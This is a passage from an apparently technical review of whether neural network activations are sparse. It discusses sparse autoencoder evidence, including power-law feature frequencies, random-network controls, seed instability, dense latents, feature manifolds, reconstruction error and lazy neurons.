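An average input therefore has about 7 active features out of a million. If the features were independent, most inputs would have between 2 and 12.

The 750 most frequent features would supply half of this total, and the rest would come from the other 999,250, each active on fewer than 1 in 1,500 inputs. Five features would be active on at least 10% of inputs and would account for about 1.1 of the 7.2. Almost all of a network's features can therefore be rare even though the features active on a given input are often common.

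The table repeats the calculation for other exponents, with the most frequent feature always active on half of the inputs.

| Exponent | Mean L0, 1 million features | Mean L0, 100 million features | Features that supply half of the L0 (of 1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 999 | 9,999 | about 250,000 |
| 1.0 | 7.2 | 9.5 | about 750 |
| 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 14 |

With an exponent of 1 or more, having a hundred times more features hardly changes the number active per input. With an exponent of 0.5, the number active grows tenfold and exceeds the number of dimensions in many models. The measured exponents of 1.0 and above therefore support the argument from rarity more strongly than the fact that most features are rare does. But these exponents cannot hold over the whole range. Under a strict 1/i law, a million features would give a mean L0 of at most 14.4, even if the top feature were always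 active, and SAEs for language models usually have a much higher L0.

The structure of concepts is another reason L0 might stay low as the number of features grows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a golden retriever, which is a type of dog, which is a type of animal. In their artificial data, a specific feature can be active only if the more general one above it is, and features under the same general one can be mutually exclusive. When both rules apply, the frequencies of the dog breeds cannot add up to more than the frequency of "dog". Splitting "dog" into a hundred breeds therefore adds at most one active feature on inputs with a dog and none on other inputs. Real concepts do not always exclude each other, since a photograph can show two breeds, but the most specific ones often do.

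### From rare things to rare features

How often something occurs does not determine how a network represents it. Suppose a network must tell apart a million people, all equally rare in its data. It could have one feature per person, so a mention of someone would activate a single feature. It could instead have 20 features, each for a yes-or-no attribute such as whether the person is a politician or still alive. Twenty attributes have 2²⁰ combinations, slightly more than a million. If each attribute applied to half of the people, a mention would activate ten of the 20 features on average. This second code is dense, even though the people are just as rare.

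Supporters of the rarity view have a good reply, based on the reasons Elhage and colleagues give for linear representations. If a person has a separate direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick that person out in one step. If the network used the 20 attributes instead, a neuron tuned to one person would respond almost as strongly to anyone who shared 19 of them. In a sentence about two people, the network would also add both sets of attributes together and lose track of which belonged to whom. A network that often needs to recognise someone therefore benefits from having a separate feature for that person, though it may still describe less important people by shared attributes.

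There is also direct evidence that networks represent some rare things individually. Elhage and colleagues mention neurons in vision models that respond to famous people and geographic regions, and the first section described features for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. These examples show that rare features exist, but not how much of a typical activation vector consists of them. Researchers are also more likely to notice and report features they can name.

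A network may also fail to represent a rare thing. A feature that is useful once in ten million tokens reduces the training loss only on those tokens, and a network with limited capacity may do better without it. This is a limited objection, because dropping rare features would make the typical feature less rare but would also leave fewer features active on each input. In the 1/i example, a network that kept only its 1,000 most frequent features would have 3.7 active per input instead of 7.2.

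The argument from rarity also doesn't establish that a feature's coefficient is zero when the property it stands for is absent. A neuron that matches a template fires more strongly the better the input fits, as Elhage and colleagues note, so a detector for dogs' ears may respond weakly to leaves and folded cloth. Its output is zero on most inputs only if the network suppresses weak responses, for instance with a negative bias followed by a ReLU. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the network does this, as well as on the assumption that the property is rare.

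### Frequencies measured with a sparse method

The firing frequencies of latents come from a tool designed to produce sparse codes. Peter and Søgaard's three SAEs all had the same ratio of active latents to total latents, which fixed the mean firing frequency at 1 in 256 before training began. Olshausen and Field point out that their penalty amounts to a prior belief about the coefficients. Choosing |x|, for example, is equivalent to assuming that the coefficients follow an exponential distribution. The algorithm pulls its estimates towards that distribution whether or not the assumption is correct.

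Han and colleagues acknowledge that their power law depends on the number of active latents. In a test on bird photographs with a smaller SAE, the search's first result was correct 51% of the time with 16 active latents per patch and 4% with 128. They attribute the drop to the loss of rare latents. That SAE had 4,608 latents, so with 128 active in each of 729 patches, a latent would activate about 20 times per image on average, and most latents would appear in most images.

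Defenders of the rarity view can reply that a limit on active latents fixes how often latents fire on average, but not how much their frequencies vary. Peter and Søgaard's smallest SAE would also have met its limit if each latent had fired on 1 in 256 tokens. The strong inequality in firing frequency must have another cause, most obviously the data. But the SAE can distort the frequencies too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, and that this encourages latents to represent mixtures of features. A latent that covers several features can fire more often than any one of them, and features without their own latent are missing from the ranking.

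The comparison with random basis functions is a better defence. Olshausen and Field applied the same penalty before and after learning, so the penalty cannot explain why kurtosis nearly tripled. The learned functions also resembled simple cells, although the algorithm had no information about neurons. In their companion paper, they conjectured that a method that optimized only for statistical independence, with no reward for sparseness, would also produce a sparse code from natural images. If so, the penalty could not be the cause of the sparsity, at least for images.

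## The view that the analysis method imposes the sparsity

Whoever trains an SAE largely determines its L0 by choosing k or the penalty weight λ. A TopK SAE with k = 32 has at most 32 active latents per input, even if the inputs are random noise. A low L0 is therefore no evidence that the network's own representation is sparse.

Good reconstruction at that L0 could be evidence that the activations themselves are sparse, since a few latents should reconstruct a typical activation vector well if it really is a sum of few feature directions. The usual score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation vector. But the score also depends on the size of the dictionary and on how unevenly the activations vary, so an explained variance of 0.85 means little without a comparison. Deng and colleagues compared real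 activations with artificial noise, and later studies trained SAEs on networks with random weights or restricted SAEs to random directions.

### What a sparsity penalty leaves out

A penalty on the coefficients can make activation vectors look sparser than they are, even if the dictionary is perfect. Ma, Liang and colleagues show this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), using a simple model of text that contains step-by-step reasoning. The activation vector has two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as a direction for the word "wait", with strength a. The other has strength b and varies from text to text, because people can word the same reasoning in many ways. It spreads at random over r further directions, all at right angles to each other and to the cue.

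The dictionary consists of exactly these r + 1 directions, so without a penalty the reconstruction would be perfect. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best code moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. This hardly affects a strong cue. The coefficients of the variable part are typically only b/√r each, however, and many fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of what remains of this part is at most

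b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√r / (2b)

For example, if a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 and the code keeps 81% of the cue's squared length. When r is 100, the code keeps about 15% of the variable part's squared length (the bound is 48%) and has about 33 active latents on average. When r is 400, it keeps about 1% (the bound is 5%) and has about 19 active latents. L0 therefore falls even though the activation vector varies in four times as many directions.

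The missing part appears as reconstruction error, so L0 alone does not show it. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. They describe their model as simplified because it concerns the best possible code, not how an SAE learns. They also tested latents that earlier methods would have labelled as reasoning features in real language models. Depending on the model and dataset, 45 to 90% of these latents activated when text without any reasoning contained a few associated words. This is consistent with SAEs favouring simple cues, but it does not measure how much of an activation vector they leave out.

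### Networks with random weights

If an SAE's latents reflect what a network has learned, they should be worse for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, with 32 active per token. They trained SAEs on each model and on three randomised versions of it:

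- the model's starting weights, from before its first training step
- the trained model with random numbers of the same mean and variance in place of each weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place

Another control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so the model received no information about the text.

These SAEs all had the same L0, so they could differ only in the quality of their sparse descriptions. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE for interpretability. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether the words highlighted in other examples activated the latent. In many settings, latents from randomised networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained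 variance did not clearly separate trained from randomised networks either, although it was often far lower for the noise control.

The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that interpretability scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. Dictionary size may be part of the reason. The SAEs had 32,768 latents for the smallest Pythia model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAEs could have a separate latent for every token.

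The variety of tokens on which a latent fires, which Heap and colleagues calculated as an entropy, did separate trained from randomised networks. It grew from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in randomised ones, because their latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens. For example, one latent in layer 24 of a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "tasks" in texts about cryptocurrency and about mitochondria. Such a latent gets a high score because it is easy to explain. The trained networks also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had a good explanation.

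Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They do not claim that networks lack sparse features, or that SAEs find nothing in a trained network beyond what they find in a random one.

### How a random network can have a sparse code

Text is already sparse before a network processes it. At the input of a Pythia model, each activation vector is the embedding of the current token. A dictionary with one direction per token would describe it exactly with an L0 of 1. Random weights need not destroy this structure. If x = c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ and a layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

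Wx = c₁(Wv₁) + … + cₙ(Wvₙ)

The directions have changed, but the coefficients have not, so just as many of them are zero.

This argument covers only the linear parts of a network. To test the nonlinear parts, Heap and colleagues created artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, and passed it through a small random network with a ReLU. SAEs found much sparser codes for the input data than for Gaussian noise at the same explained variance. For the network's outputs, the difference was small, apparently because the network had made the noise easier to describe sparsely. Random weights may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

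SAEs reconstructed the noise control's activations poorly, which suggests that the input matters. But that control had trained weights, so passing noise through a randomised transformer would be a more direct test. Chess offers some indirect evidence. Heap and colleagues mention work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the input the way particular words are rare in text.

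If a random network inherits its sparsity from text, that sparsity is a property of the activation vectors, not an artefact of the SAE. This would support the argument from rarity, but only for features that represent individual tokens.

### SAEs with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and limited what the SAE could learn. In their Frozen Decoder, every latent has a fixed random direction. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so the SAE can learn the directions but has little influence on which inputs activate each latent.

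The table gives results for layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160 and 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. The probing scores measure how accurately a simple classifier can sort texts, for example by language or topic, using one or five latents. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether replacing latents can change one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

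| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Korznikov and colleagues say that the controls match fully trained SAEs, but this summary uses the best control for each score. The Frozen Decoder came close on probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder on editing, but no single control did well on everything. Across three layers of two models, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three runs per condition,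 some of the remaining differences may have been too small to detect.

The editing score was also a weak test outside this layer. It averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One control on the language model Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, but still scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained SAE of the same type.

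The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so each latent can move much closer to a real feature. Even small movements raised the explained variance substantially, from 0.43 with fixed, uniformly random directions to 0.69 when Korznikov and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.95, which allows a turn of up to 18 degrees.

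The figure of 0.43 matters for the question of sparsity because a long dictionary can achieve a moderately good reconstruction at low L0 without containing any of the network's features. A set of 160 random directions chosen without looking at the activation vector would capture on average only about 7% (160/2,304) of its squared length. Choosing the best 160 from a list of 73,728 captures far more, even though the directions have nothing to do with the network.

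The increase from 0.43 to 0.85 shows that learned directions fit the activations better than random ones, but not that the activations are sparse. Learned directions would also do better on dense activations that vary mostly within a small number of dimensions. A high explained variance also does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions. On artificial data with 3,200 features of very unequal frequency, about 20 active at a time, three of the four SAE designs reached an explained variance of 0.71 but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

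Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the similar point that a feature can be easy to describe in words even if the network doesn't use it.

### Different latents from the same activations

SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activation vectors can learn different latents. Where they differ, the latents cannot all be the network's own features, and the number of latents active on an input may depend more on the decomposition than on the network.

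Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The SAEs shared 42% of 32,768 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M and 30% of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

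Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Overlap between SAEs fell when they had more latents or more active latents per input, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

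SAEs that reconstruct activations well can still learn different latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its latents had a close match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Most other scores, including interpretability, did not improve steadily with more data.

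These results are compatible with activation vectors having sparse descriptions. If anything, they suggest that the vectors have many such descriptions of similar quality. If so, the network does not necessarily represent 50 features on an input just because one dictionary describes the activation vector with 50 latents.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) consider the instability less serious. In *Position*, they argue that consistent latents are achievable and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents of TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This measure differs from the share of latents above a threshold, since an average of 0.80 could mean that 60% of latents match perfectly and 40% have a similarity of only 0.5. In an artificial test, TopK recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. Paulo and Belrose found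 the opposite ranking for stability in GPT-2. The artificial test had only 16 features, and Song and colleagues set k to the true number of active ones, which is unknown for a language model.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of one SAE had a counterpart in the others. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. Many had one in almost every other SAE, and a smaller group had one in almost none.

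Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Removing stable latents also reduced the explained variance of the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A count over the whole dictionary therefore understates how much two SAEs agree on a typical input, at least in this layer. The pattern was less simple in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, where the most frequent latents were shared and the rarest were not, but many unshared latents fired more often than the average shared one.

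Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable latents are not noise. Although the individual directions differ between runs, together they occupy a similar part of activation space, so each SAE may be using different axes for the same region. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. However, the region is large enough that even two random subspaces of its size would overlap considerably. Its effective number of dimensions was around 60% of the total, compared with 80% for stable latents.

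A stable region would still not determine L0, the number of active latents. For the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 small, one SAE might have a latent for each day, with one active at a time, while another might encode position along two axes, with two latents active for most days. In a TopK SAE, the total would be the same in both cases, because a second latent for the weekday would leave one fewer for the rest of the activation vector.

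## The view that part of every activation is dense

The third view is that the signals a language model represents at every token form a dense part of every activation vector, alongside the many rare features. For example, every token has a position in its sentence, which helps to predict when a full stop is due, and the model always has some degree of confidence about the next token. The argument from rarity doesn't cover signals like these.

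This is compatible with a low L0, since a few dozen dense signals add at most a few dozen active features per input. Recognising them is harder. A signal such as confidence varies in both directions around its average, but an SAE's latents can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to represent it, one for values above the average and one for those below. Each would be active on roughly half of all tokens.

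### Dense latents in Gemma-2-2B

SAEs do contain dense latents, which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) define in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Most of their analysis used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection, with 16,384 latents for each layer of Gemma-2-2B.

To find opposite pairs, they compared each latent with every other latent in the same SAE, multiplying the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions. A latent's score was its highest product. A score near 1 means that the latent has a partner with nearly opposite weights. Two nearly identical latents would also score near 1, but none were found. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper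 on the same phenomenon, the two latents in a pair never fire together.

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six kinds, using an automatic test for each.

| Kind | What it follows | Test | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text in all layers |
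| Context-binding | One of the main topics of the current text | Steering changes the topic as expected in over 75% of the cases where it changes | Middle |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies there | Last |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter | Last |
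| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word type predicts firing with a score above 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5 | Early |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variation | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Many |

The nullspace latents include the clearest example of a confidence signal. The model's last matrix, the unembedding, turns an activation vector into a score for each possible next token, and some directions in the vector barely affect these scores. In layer 25, the activity of one pair of latents in these directions correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy. Most of this effect disappeared when Sun and colleagues froze the scale factor of the normalisation step, which rescales the activation vector before the unembedding.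 The likely mechanism is that a larger value in this direction makes the vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks the vector's other components and the differences between token scores become smaller.

Context-binding latents are harder to reconcile with the definition of a feature as a fixed property. One pair from layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues added one latent's direction to the activations while the model wrote a continuation, then asked a second language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven best pairs, the second model was undecided in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. These directions may be temporary labels for whatever topics the text contains,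 but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they could also represent an abstract property that nobody has managed to describe.

The number of dense latents was stable across the middle layers and rose in the last two. The directions of dense latents in layers 0 to 4 occupied similar parts of activation space, as did those in layers 10 to 22, but the two groups overlapped less with each other. The last few layers differed from both. This fits the change in what dense latents do, from tracking position and word type in early layers to controlling the output in the last ones.

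Dense latents make up a tiny part of the dictionary, even in the last layer. The 21 dense alphabet latents in layer 25 were about 20% of that layer's dense latents, which implies roughly 105 dense latents out of 16,384. Each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add at least 10 to the mean L0. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

### Signal or artefact

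The opposing view is that dense latents result from how people train SAEs. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue for this in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. An L0 penalty depends only on the sum of the firing frequencies. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as ten that each fire on 5%, so the SAE will use a dense latent whenever this reduces the reconstruction error. The same is true of TopK.

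They therefore added a term that grows with the square of the firing frequency, so that a latent with firing frequency p has a penalty of, for example, p + p²/0.1. The penalty is now 3.0 for the latent that fires on half of all tokens and 0.75 in total for the ten that fire on 5%. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the larger model Gemma 2 9B, the added term largely eliminated the dense latents and hardly changed the rest of the firing-frequency histogram. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the plain L0 penalty at the same L0. Average interpretability, with each latent weighted by its firing frequency, stayed the same or improved.

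Dense latents may also be an artefact of the encoder. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced SAEs with a learned threshold for each latent, describes a direction along which the encoder's output is high when a feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. A plain ReLU passes any positive output, so the latent would often fire without the feature. The lack of a learned threshold can't be the whole explanation, since the Gemma Scope SAEs have learned thresholds and still contain dense latents.

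Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artefact of training by changing the data and keeping the training method the same. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a layer 25 SAE from every activation vector, then trained a new SAE on the remainder. It learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the SAE trained on that remainder learned many more dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

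The experiment rules out the idea that training produces dense latents regardless of what the activations contain, because the new SAE would then have learned replacements. A stricter control would have removed an equal share of the variance, since dense latents probably account for much more of it than the same number of other latents.

The experiment does not show that each dense latent is a feature, or even that the network has dense features. Suppose that 1,000 features are each active on 1 in 1,000 tokens, independently, and that all their directions lean slightly towards a common direction u. Then 63% of tokens have at least one of these features active, so a latent for u could fire on most tokens although every feature is rare. Removing u would remove this latent just as it would remove a real dense signal. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such mixtures. They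 also warn that the latents may span the right subspace along the wrong axes. The workshop paper supports this warning, as it found that changing the SAE's random starting weights changed the latents but not the subspace they spanned.

The success of the new penalty is also consistent with the signals being dense, because an SAE can replace one latent for position with twenty that each cover a range of positions. No latent is then dense, but the position signal is still present on every token. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* made a similar objection, that splitting the latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's features. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith were unsure whether their penalty was an improvement.

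### Features that need several dimensions

The commenter also suggested that dense latents might be parts of common features with several dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) extended the definition of a feature to cover these. A feature is irreducible if it can't be split into independent features or into features that never occur together. For example, the two coordinates of a point on a circle aren't independent, because one almost determines the other, and they do occur together, because both are nonzero at most points.

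They used SAEs to search for such features and found the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, along with similar circles for the months. They report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. They also report that the circles represent time continuously, with an expression such as "early morning" shifting the representation of a day towards the day before.

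Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that the representation of the days is continuous. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's later activations changed little near each day and rapidly in between, which suggests seven separate states. Clock times shifted the representation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours.

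Gupta and colleagues also tried prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Greater uncertainty mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle along one day's spoke, rather than around the circle towards the other day. Such a spoke behaves much like an ordinary feature with a coefficient, so seven directions with one active at a time would be a reasonable description of the days of the week, even though the directions lie in a plane. But days of the week are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

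### A circle tiled by latents

When a feature varies continuously, the number of active latents depends on how the SAE divides it up. Suppose a feature is present on every input and its value is a point on a circle of radius 1, with all points equally likely. Suppose also that an SAE has n latents for this feature, with directions spaced evenly around the circle, δ = 360°/n apart.

The two latents on either side of a point can reproduce it exactly. If the point lies at an angle φ past the first latent, the coefficients are

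sin(δ − φ)/sin δ and sin φ/sin δ

With eight latents, δ is 45 degrees. A point 15 degrees past one latent has a coefficient of about 0.71 on that latent and 0.37 on the next, and the other six are inactive. If the SAE can use only one latent, the nearest is the best choice, and the error is the component of the point perpendicular to that latent. The table gives averages over the circle.

| Latents | Firing frequency of each, two active | Sum of coefficients, two active | Squared length missed, one active |
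|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 25% | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 8% | 1.01 | 0.6% |

Every row contains one feature, but that feature adds 1 or 2 to L0 and takes up between 4 and 24 places in the dictionary, so L0 counts pieces of features. Firing frequencies are just as misleading. With 24 latents, each latent falls below the 10% cut-off for density, although the feature is present on every input. With four, each latent fires on half of all inputs and has a partner in the opposite direction, the same pattern Sun and colleagues found. Opposite pairs could therefore belong to separate one-dimensional signals or to a plane that contains a single feature.

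An SAE with an L1 penalty would divide the circle finely, because the penalty is on the sum of the coefficients, which falls as n increases (third column). In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found this kind of tiling with 4, 8 and 24 latents. The loss continued to fall slightly until the circle had dozens of latents.

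A manifold is a smooth shape such as a circle, a curve or the surface of a sphere. Michaud and colleagues worried that common manifolds could absorb latents that would otherwise represent rare features. In a simulation with one manifold and many ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Whether this happens in practice depends on how quickly the benefit of extra latents declines. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs did not tile the shape with latents, and extra latents soon stopped helping. Real features may well vary in strength like this, so Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

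Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling in a real model. They used prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as temperature, colour or the year, and found that the activations in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B formed smooth, low-dimensional shapes. They then trained SAEs of five designs with an L0 of 64, 128 or 256. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span each shape, about as many as the shape has dimensions, but the reconstruction kept improving well beyond that number. When the prompts varied the year, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so fired for one year in every ten, and others that responded to the decade.

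Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, because many overlapping latents share one shape and no small group accounts for it. In artificial data with known shapes, small groups of latents captured the shapes best at an intermediate L0, and a higher L0 led to more redundant latents per point. Raising an SAE's L0 can therefore split features into more pieces without revealing any more features.

### The error that SAEs leave

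If part of every activation vector is dense, a sparse code should have trouble reproducing that part. SAEs always leave an error, the difference between the activation vector and its reconstruction. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error seemed to approach a floor above zero as SAEs grew. They speculated that activations include a component with denser structure, such as Gaussian noise.

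In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map from activation vectors to the SAE's error, using about 247,000 vectors from each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out vectors, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

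Some of an SAE's error would be linearly predictable from the activation by chance. Suppose an SAE explained 80% of the variance, and its error were uncorrelated with the rest of the activation and spread across directions in the same proportions. The best linear prediction of the error would then be a fifth of the activation vector, which would explain 20% of the error's variance. That prediction would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the activation vector, whereas the predictions of Engels, Smith and Tegmark had a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The error is therefore concentrated in certain directions, which SAEs consistently fail to reproduce.

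A dense signal would have this effect, but so would missing sparse features. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its coefficient, and a linear map can recover the coefficient from the activation vector as long as other features' directions do not overlap too much with this one. Two findings suggest that missing features are part of the explanation. The linear part of the error shrank as SAEs gained more latents, and O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, found that SAEs trained only on medical text explained up to 20% more variance, apparently because they could use more latents for medical features. Neither finding rules out a dense component, since Engels, Smith and Tegmark expected some linear error to remain even in very large SAEs. They suggest adding a small dense channel to SAEs for the directions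 that are hard to code sparsely.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same size when SAEs with the same L0 had more latents. It also seems to contain fewer missing features than the linear part. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, and neither SAE explained even half of the variance in its data. Adding the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction still improved the model's predictions about as much as expected from its size.

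The nonlinear part of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) error may consist of nonlinear functions of the features, which an SAE of any size could not represent as a sum of directions. A poor encoder is a less likely cause. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark kept the same dictionary and chose the active latents with a slower, more accurate search, the total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

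## Whether sparsity comes from the data or from training

Any estimate of how many features are active depends on a trained dictionary. Neurons are easier to study because each neuron in a ReLU layer is either active or exactly zero on a given token, so one can count the zeros without an SAE. Neurons mostly remain sparse even when a network trains on data without structure. We would not expect this if sparsity came only from the data, as the argument from rarity suggests for features.

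These neurons belong to a transformer's feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Neuron i computes pᵢ, a weighted sum of the layer's input, and applies the ReLU to get its activation, aᵢ. The layer multiplies each aᵢ by the neuron's output weight vector, wᵢ, and sums the results over all neurons.

### The lazy neuron study

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2023), Li, You and colleagues counted active neurons in transformers for text and images. On average, a token activated 3.0% of the neurons in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B16, an image classifier whose tokens are patches of the image. These shares are about 92 and 194 of the 3,072 neurons in each feedforward layer. Before training, the share was about 50%, because random weights make a neuron's summed input equally likely to be positive or negative. Training lowered the share even though nothing in the loss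 rewarded sparsity.

Li and colleagues recorded the first layer of a trained T5 on 409,600 tokens to check whether the low average came from a few neurons that were always active while the rest never were. Every neuron fired at least once, and about 93.5% fired on fewer than 10% of tokens. A few fired on about half.

Larger models had a lower percentage of active neurons. In a T5 with 32 layers, fewer than 1% of neurons were active in many of the middle layers, and no layer of the shallower versions was that sparse. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage, but it raised the number of active neurons (L0).

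### Training on random data

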